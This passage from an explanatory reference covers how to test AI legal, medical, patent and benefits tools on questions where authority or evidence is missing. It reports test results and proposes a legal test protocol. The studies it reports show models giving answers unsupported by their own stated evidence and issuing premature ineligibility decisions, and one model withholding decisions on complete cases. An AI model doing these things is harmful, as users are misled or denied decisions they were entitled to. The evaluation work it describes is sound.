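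Inventing a case takes less work than reversing a real holding, but a tool can expose an invented case by looking up its name, without any legal analysis, so success is weak evidence that the tool can report harder absences. Inventions can also become known, as with the fictional Judge Wilgarten, who already appears in a work from 1989. Reversing a real holding is a better test because the contrary authority is known. Magesh and colleagues chose holdings to reverse from judges' one-line summaries in randomly selected documents. In case the law had changed, they were prepared to accept a real decision that supported the reversed version, but no tool produced one.

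### Pairing each absence with a similar question

If the unanswerable questions in a test look different from the answerable ones, a tool can score well by recognising their style. Xie and colleagues reduced this risk by matching each of 594 unanswerable questions with an answerable one of similar meaning and length. For example, they matched the unanswerable question of how many eggs tigers lay with the question of how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

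Pairs also allow stricter scoring. A tool that always reports absence gets half the questions right in a balanced test, but it gets no credit if the tester requires both answers in a pair to be correct.

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their pairs by copying an answerable problem and deleting the information needed to solve it. The legal equivalent would be deleting "in Raleigh" from the text-message question. The best response would then be to ask where the case is, so these pairs test whether a tool detects a missing fact rather than missing law.

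The method of creating an absence can reverse a study's main result. In *DeclineCraft*, one round of retrieval made models significantly better at acknowledging missing knowledge in 38 of 40 comparisons, but search made them worse in the tests by Xie and colleagues. This may be partly because Xie and colleagues allowed up to ten searches, since letting models search again also worsened performance in most of the *DeclineCraft* comparisons. Xie and colleagues also used different questions. A model that correctly answers that tigers don't lay eggs may become less likely to do so after retrieving text about tigers. A legal test should therefore create absences in more than one way.

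### Seven types of test question

Taranukhin and Shwartz list seven families of stress test. The examples below apply them to the Shift Notice Act.

| Family | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Which Supreme Court case approved text messages?" | Explains that the Court has not ruled |
| Near-miss authority | A controlling decision covers email but not text messages | Does not treat it as deciding the point |
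| Temporal shift | The same question before and after the Fourth Circuit's ruling | Reports absence before and cites the ruling after |
| Hierarchy conflict | A district judge later disagrees with the Fourth Circuit | Reports that the Fourth Circuit's decision controls |
| Public-user underspecification | "My boss texted me. Is that legal?" | Gives general information and asks for the place and date |
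| Source omission | The search results leave out a controlling exception | Limits its claims and warns about gaps in the search |
| Cross-jurisdiction transfer | The Sixth Circuit's rule, for a worker in Raleigh | Presents it as persuasive only |

When a higher authority conflicts with lower ones, the higher one controls, so questions about such conflicts can be used to measure false reports of absence. Lexis+ AI failed a question of this kind when it listed *Lapham* beside two lower-court decisions. A test made only of questions without authority would miss that error.

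### Disputed, outdated and incomplete labels

Lawyers will disagree about some labels. One measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, the graders' 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.77, which implies that they would have agreed on about 37% of responses by chance.

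That figure describes agreement about responses. Agreement about whether the law is settled could be lower, and low agreement is itself informative. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend recording disagreement about unsettled law instead of forcing a consensus. But a tester should not treat every disagreement as proof that a question is unsettled. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses appeals in which a judge dissented to find questions that divide experts. The majority's ruling in such an appeal may still be controlling authority from the day it appears.

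Labels also go out of date. A question about Raleigh that was undecided in May could be settled in June, so each label needs a date and a saved copy of the sources behind it. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest keeping the old question to test whether a tool can apply the law of an earlier date.

Answer keys can also be wrong from the start, as the Labor Department's report was. If 15% of a test's absence labels are false, roughly the share estimated for that report, a perfect tool will appear to detect only 85% of absences. Whenever any tool cites an authority where the key says none exists, the tester should check that authority. Correcting the key only where one tool disagrees with it would favour that tool. These checks won't reveal authorities that every tool missed, so the tester should also repeat the search for a random sample of the absence labels.

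### Leaked questions

*RefusalBench* (2025) warns that models can memorise a fixed set of questions and proposes generating new ones. Keeping the questions private also helps, and Magesh and colleagues withheld half of theirs. But a tester can usually reach a commercial legal tool only through the vendor's own service, so the vendor receives every question. The vendor could then correct those particular errors without fixing their cause. A repeat test therefore needs some questions that no vendor has seen. Testers can find these every year in the new questions that courts certify and the new disagreements between circuits.

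### How many questions are enough

Suppose a tool correctly reports absence on 18 of 20 questions. Its measured detection rate is 90%, but another 20 questions could easily give a different result. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. For a measured rate *p* on *n* questions, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 out of 20, the range is about 70% to 97%. A tool at the bottom of that range would miss three absences in ten, and one at the top would miss three in a hundred. With 180 out of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 93%. Lexis+ AI's 16 correct responses to the 22 false-premise questions give a range of 52% to 87%.

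The lower the false report rate, the more questions a tester needs to confirm it. To show with 95% confidence that tool A had reached the rate of about 0.4% calculated above, a tester would have to ask about 680 settled questions without seeing one false report. Asking the same question several times shows how consistent a tool is, but the repeats do not count as additional questions.

To compare two tools, a tester can give both the same questions and look only at those where one was right and the other wrong. If A is right on 12 of these and B on 4, A may still be no better than B, because two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

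### A test protocol

The protocol below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. It is for a law library or large firm that wants to compare two or three tools.

| Questions | Number | How to make the settled version |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit splits, in a circuit that has not ruled | 50 pairs | Ask about a circuit that has ruled |
| Certified questions still pending | 20 pairs | Use a similar certified question that the state court has answered |
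| Conflicting controlling decisions | 20 pairs | Use a similar conflict that a higher court has resolved |
| False premises, mostly reversed holdings | 30 pairs | Ask for the real holding |
| Near-miss authority | 30 pairs | Change one fact so that the authority applies |
| Ordinary questions from past research | 200 | Already settled |

1. Before writing questions, specify the jurisdictions, the date and the kinds of source that count. Check a random sample of past research requests to estimate how often the users' questions lack authority.
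2. Have two lawyers label each question independently, before anyone sees the tools' responses. For every absence, run two searches of different kinds, such as a text search and a citator search. Score questions on which the lawyers still disagree separately.
3. Write down the grading rules and the error weights, and deposit a dated copy with someone outside the project.
4. Word the questions as users would. Ask each one in a new session, in random order, and give it to all the tools in the same week. Save the full responses and any search logs. Repeat 50 randomly chosen questions three times to see how much the responses vary.
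5. Remove the product names and have lawyers place each response in the table. If a response presents wrong authority as settled law, put it in that column even if it also contains a warning. Record separately whether the answer was right, whether the source was right, and what kind of absence the tool reported.
6. Check every authority that a tool cites for a question labeled as lacking one. If the label was wrong, correct it for all the tools and publish the number of corrections.
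7. Publish the whole table and the four rates with their ranges. Give the share of reports that are right at the users' own rate of missing authority, and also at 5% and 20%. Show the cost under several sets of weights.
8. Keep half of the pairs private. Run the test again after a major product update, with new questions added.

With 150 questions that lack authority and 350 settled ones, this design would measure a detection rate near 75% to within about seven percentage points, and a false report rate near 10% to within about three. If each of the two lawyers spends an hour on every question that lacks authority, labelling those questions alone takes 300 hours. A smaller firm could use 60 pairs, but then if the measured detection rate were 75%, the true rate could be anywhere from 63% to 84%. That is precise enough to identify a tool that almost never reports absence, but not to choose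 between two tools of similar quality.

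## Missing evidence in medicine, patents and public benefits

Doctors, patent examiners and benefits officials also have to act when a search finds nothing, but that result commits them to different things.

| Field | What people search | What "nothing found" means | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Published and ongoing studies | The search found no study of the required kind | Clinicians, guideline writers and research funders |
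| Patents | Documents made public before the application | No document found describes the whole invention | The examiner, and later the inventor's competitors |
| Public benefits | The claimant's file | The file lacks a fact that the rules require | The official who decides the claim |

### Medical reviews that find no studies

A systematic review gathers the studies that address one medical question. Reviewers decide in advance which patients, treatments, comparisons and study designs count, then search for studies, judge their quality and combine the results. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, publishes the best-known collection of these reviews. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) found that 376 of the 4,320 Cochrane reviews in August 2010 (8.7%) had no eligible studies.

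Researchers have usually studied the subject of an empty review. These reviews listed an average of 9.6 studies that the reviewers had considered and excluded, and one listed 124. All but 88 of the 376 mentioned at least one excluded, ongoing or unassessed study. Some reviews are empty because the treatment is new or the question is very narrow. Others are empty because they accept only certain study designs, such as randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. British health technology assessments can consider other designs, but *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* found that two (7%) of the reviews in its sample from 2014 were also empty.

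Researchers disagree about what reviewers may conclude from an empty review. Yaffe and colleagues describe a 2007 proposal that reviewers should report what they observed in the ineligible studies. Critics replied that conclusions drawn from studies the reviewers had ruled out in advance could be biased and mislead readers. The two positions are largely compatible, since reviewers can list each excluded study and the reason it was ineligible without recommending a treatment. The strong report for Raleigh treated the Sixth Circuit's decision in the same way.

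Empty reviews can also go out of date. Fifty-six of the 376 had not been updated in more than five years, and a single eligible trial published in that time would have made the review's conclusion false. They can be hard to find too, because their wording varies. *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing* (2026) identified 15 empty reviews in nursing, which variously used the phrases "no eligible studies", "no results" or "no studies were included". A researcher looking for a report of absence therefore faces the same vocabulary problem as one looking for a case about text messages.

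### No evidence of benefit and evidence of no benefit

Suppose a patient asks whether a vitamin prevents migraines. If nobody has run a trial, there is no evidence of benefit. If several large trials found the same number of migraines with the vitamin as with a placebo, there is evidence of no benefit. The first answer might justify a trial, and the second is a reason to stop buying the vitamin. A small trial with an unclear result falls in between.

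*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can distinguish missing evidence from inconclusive evidence and from evidence of no difference. The researchers wrote 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used, so the models did not have to search. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher or lower with one treatment than another. The models could also answer "no difference", "uncertain effect" (researchers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion) or "insufficient data" (no study had enough data to analyse).

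The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions. Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they often confused with "no difference". One question compared daily Covid tests for pupils with ten days of isolation at home. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the plausible range was wide. All 24 models got it wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a result for symptomatic infections compatible with anything from 25% fewer to 22% more.

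Cochrane reviewers often use the GRADE system to rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. The models agreed with reviewers less often as certainty fell. Telling the models to assess each study's design and level of evidence did not remove this pattern, and it cut DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Polzak and colleagues also left out empty reviews, which are reviews that found no eligible studies. For the "insufficient data" questions, they supplied studies of the right treatment with the wrong outcome or comparison, which are similar to near-miss authorities in law.

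### Medical tests of "no evidence"

Wang and Chen (2026) ran a much larger test in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*. The models answered questions from Cochrane abstracts and clinical guidelines from memory, choosing "yes", "no" or "no evidence". The table shows the same types of rates used above for legal tools, with the false report rates calculated from the study's figures.

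| | GPT-5, Cochrane | GPT-4o-mini, Cochrane | GPT-4o-mini, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions labeled "no evidence" | 1,054 of 8,530 | 1,054 of 8,530 | 316 of 10,456 |
| Detection rate | 37% | 17% | 61% |
| False report rate | 12% | 10% | 36% |
| Share of reports that are right | 30% | 19% | 5% |

GPT-5 failed to identify most of the Cochrane questions for which evidence was missing, and about 900 of its roughly 1,300 "no evidence" answers were wrong. One response noted that there were no randomised trials of a shoulder operation but still gave "yes" as the answer to whether the operation helped.

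The labels are somewhat suspect because GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the answer key. Human reviewers accepted 85% of a sample, and they disagreed mainly because one of them distinguished "no" from "no evidence" differently. Wang and Chen at one point describe "no evidence" as the absence of statistically significant findings, which would include questions that trials had tested. Some guideline questions also lack context. One asks whether "an intervention" is acceptable because it does little harm, but doesn't name the intervention. The answer in the key is "yes", but "no evidence" would be a defensible reply.

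The wording of questions mattered too. People who wrote questions from the same kind of abstract often asked whether any trials existed. GPT-4o usually wrote questions as if trials existed, just as Schwartz had prompted ChatGPT as if favourable cases existed. GPT-5 answered only 49% of the 75 human-written questions correctly.

Giving GPT-4o-mini the top three abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research, raised its accuracy on a sample of Cochrane questions from 60% to 80%. Both figures combine all three possible answers, so the gain could have come entirely from questions that have evidence.

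Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) examined the effect of retrieved text more directly in *CLADE*. One of their questions asks the model which of five diseases the drug lovastatin treats, with "Not enough information to tell" as a sixth option. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fat, but the retrieved page mentions only hyperlipidemia in general.

The model Qwen2.5 7B chose "not enough information" 84% of the time when the page named neither the disease nor its family, but only 55% of the time when the page named only the family. To check the cause, the researchers took pages that named the right disease and either replaced the name with the family's or deleted the sentence containing it. Three models abstained 17 percentage points less often when the name was replaced than when the sentence was deleted. About half of the extra answers prompted by pages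 naming only the family were wrong. An explicit instruction to abstain when the page gave only a broad category did not solve the problem.

The models were small and about two years old, so the effect may differ in size for current products. The mechanism is still a worry in law, where a search on text messages could easily return a passage about "electronic notice" in general.

Evidence from a reputable source can still mislead a model. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, had models label health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed (the evidence does not settle the claim either way). PubMed abstracts helped with claims about research papers but often misled the models on public-health claims, which may depend on guidelines or news reports. When a claim's source article was known, the search ranked it in the top ten only 22% of the time.

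Some designers give the system fixed wording for when a search finds too little evidence. *MedTrust-RAG* (2025) prescribes a statement that begins "Insufficient evidence was identified in the retrieved content", which properly limits the claim to one search.

Tests of commercial medical tools have mostly not isolated questions for which the evidence is missing. *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models' Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared eight products on 12 questions by the key concepts their answers covered. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) broke answers into single facts and compared them with Cochrane's conclusions, also without separating out those questions. Consumer products, including Google AI Overview and the clinicians'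 assistant OpenEvidence, had F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.52, although they could have found the Cochrane review online.

### Patent searches and novelty

A patent examiner searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, papers and other public documents. *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026) describes the test for novelty as a comparison of each feature of a patent claim with that material. (A claim here is a sentence that defines what the patent would protect.)

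Suppose an inventor claims a bicycle lock with a motion sensor, a solar panel and a siren. A 1998 magazine article describing a lock with all three would show that the invention is not new. An article describing only two would not, although the examiner might still reject the claim as obvious. No search can prove that the lock is new, because such an article may be in a magazine that nobody searched. When a search finds nothing, the patent office grants the patent because US law entitles the applicant to one unless the office can show a reason to refuse, so the grant doesn't certify that the lock is new.

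Later disputes can reveal documents the examiner missed. If the inventor sues a rival manufacturer, the rival may have millions of dollars at stake and can pay people to search old catalogues and foreign libraries. If they find the 1998 article, the rival can ask a court to hold the patent invalid or ask the Patent Office to reconsider it, because the article was already public and the lock was therefore not new. Such challenges reveal only some of the missed documents, since few people would pay to attack a patent that earns nothing.

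*Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 real US patent applications. The agents could search about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers, open promising documents and write an examiner's report. The researchers confirmed that the collection held every document the human examiners had cited, so if an agent missed one, it was not because the document was unavailable.

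The best agent, Claude Opus 5, retrieved 48.7% of the examiners' documents, opened 35.6% and relied on 32.4% in its reports, but its decisions matched theirs 87% of the time. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, matched slightly more decisions while using only 19.5% of the documents. Examiners reject most applications at first, so an agent can often reach the same decision without finding the same evidence. An inventor or competitor who saw only the 87% agreement rate would greatly overestimate how much of the evidence the agent had found.

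The recall figures may understate the agents' performance, because an agent gets no credit for finding a different but equally damaging document. They also include documents cited for reasons other than novelty. The decision figure combines wrong rejections with cases in which the agent wrongly found nothing to object to, and only the second kind is a false report of absence. The test supports the earlier advice to vary the method of search, because agents with keyword, ranked and nearest-match tools together retrieved more than agents with any one of them alone.

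### *Learning When Not to Decide*

In unemployment insurance, the law may be clear while the case file is incomplete. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues studied this problem with Colorado's labor department in *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026). As a warning, they cite Michigan, where an automated system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud in 2015 without adequate evidence.

One of their cases concerns a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Under Colorado's guidance, officials consider whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. The file includes the usual local pay ($32 to $38) and the employer's explanation (budget trouble). It does not record whether the worker objected or whether colleagues took the same cut, so a careful official would ask about both before deciding.

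The researchers wrote 250 questions and withheld one to four critical facts from 56% of them, so that the right response to those was "inconclusive". They gave four AI systems the same Colorado statutes, regulations and official guidance with a standard prompt. They then tested three of the systems again with detailed instructions to defer when critical facts were missing.

| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, detailed prompt | Incomplete cases, detailed prompt |
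|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the systems averaged 15% on incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the worker ineligible in 68% of them, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The prompt partly caused these errors, because it asked for a "clear determination" and never mentioned that the system could defer. The detailed prompt fixed this problem and helped a great deal, but GPT 5.2 then withheld decisions in cases that had all the necessary facts.

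Models were generally less likely to notice a gap when less was missing. With the standard prompt, GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of cases that lacked four facts, but in far fewer of the other cases. Similarly, *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) reports that a language model abstained on all 1,000 medical notes when the evidence was removed, but on only 67% when just the clue about timing was hidden.

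Afane and colleagues propose a method called SPEC, which makes the system look for gaps before it decides. It retrieves the relevant law and guidance as complete passages, and three agents then work in sequence:

1. The first lists what the law requires, including statutory elements, factors to consider and principles from cases. It does not assess the claim.
2. The second compares each item with the file and marks it as satisfied, quoting the relevant words, or as unaddressed. It then judges whether each gap could affect the outcome. A conflict between the worker's account and the employer's counts as a gap.
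3. The third reviews both steps and can overrule the second. If a critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and names the missing facts.

Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. The fairest comparison is with the same model under the detailed prompt, which scored 90% on complete cases and 44% on incomplete ones. Separating the jobs seems to matter, since accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 75% when one agent did all three jobs and to 70% when the second agent reviewed its own work.

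The researchers acknowledge that they tested one programme in one state and created the gaps by deleting facts. Real files also contain vague statements and facts whose relevance people dispute. SPEC needs more computation than a single prompt, and the state's guides are not public, which limits replication. The same team wrote the questions and designed the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

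They also cite a study in which real officials sought more facts in 87% of claims, and expect SPEC's advantage to be even larger on such a caseload. That holds against systems that rarely defer, but not against GPT 5.2 with the detailed prompt. If 87% of claims were incomplete, GPT 5.2 would be right about 87% of the time and SPEC about 89%, so the gap would shrink from nine points to two. Out of 1,000 claims, SPEC would decide about 96 too early and about 116 correctly, so more than 40% of its decisions would be premature. The share of incomplete claims may be lower than 87%, however, because officials may sometimes ask for facts they don't need.

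### Missing facts and missing law

Afane and colleagues distinguish missing evidence, the problem they study, from uncertainty about what a rule means. In the Raleigh case, the file might not show when the worker received the text message, but a telephone call or a copy of the message could supply that fact. Before the Fourth Circuit ruled, even a complete file would have left open whether a text message counts as written notice.

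A tool that returns "inconclusive" in both situations leaves the user to guess whether to call the client or research the law. It needs two labels, and it should usually check the law first, because the law determines which facts matter. If text messages never count as written notice, it doesn't matter when the message arrived.

SPEC probably would not reliably detect missing law. Its first agent builds the checklist from the statutes, cases and guidance it receives. If none of them addresses text messages, the checklist may contain only "written notice", and the second agent could mark that item as satisfied because the employer's text message consists of written words. A legal version would need another column recording the authority for each step from the fact to the rule.

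### What legal research can borrow

The most useful thing to borrow from medicine is the protocol. A lawyer could write down the question, the relevant courts and the planned searches before seeing any results. This would make it harder to stop early when finding nothing is convenient. A list of rejected cases with reasons, like Cochrane's list of excluded studies, would let a colleague spot a case the lawyer had wrongly dismissed. The patent examiner's feature-by-feature comparison would also help with decisions that nearly answer the question, since it shows which part each decision leaves open.

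Legal research tools could use medicine's grades of certainty to rate their searches, but should not use them to rate the authorities themselves. A tool could rate its search "high" if it had read every decision citing the Shift Notice Act, and "low" if it had only tried three versions of "text message". Ten good trials should usually outweigh one weak trial, but one poorly reasoned Fourth Circuit decision controls in Raleigh even if ten other circuits disagree. A lawyer also cannot average decisions from the Sixth and Ninth Circuits, as a reviewer might combine two trials.

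Jurisdiction has no close medical equivalent. A drug trial in Ohio is evidence about patients in North Carolina unless the patients differ in some relevant way, whereas a Sixth Circuit decision is only persuasive authority in North Carolina.

Medical researchers also publish some of their empty results, which is unusual and lets later searches find them. Xie and colleagues found that only 13% to 22% of the documents models retrieved for unanswerable general-knowledge questions contained evidence that the answer was missing or unknown. Most legal search memos stay in a firm's files, but the firm could make them searchable under one standard phrase, which would avoid the problem with the nursing reviews. Each memo would also need a date and an alert for new decisions citing the statute.
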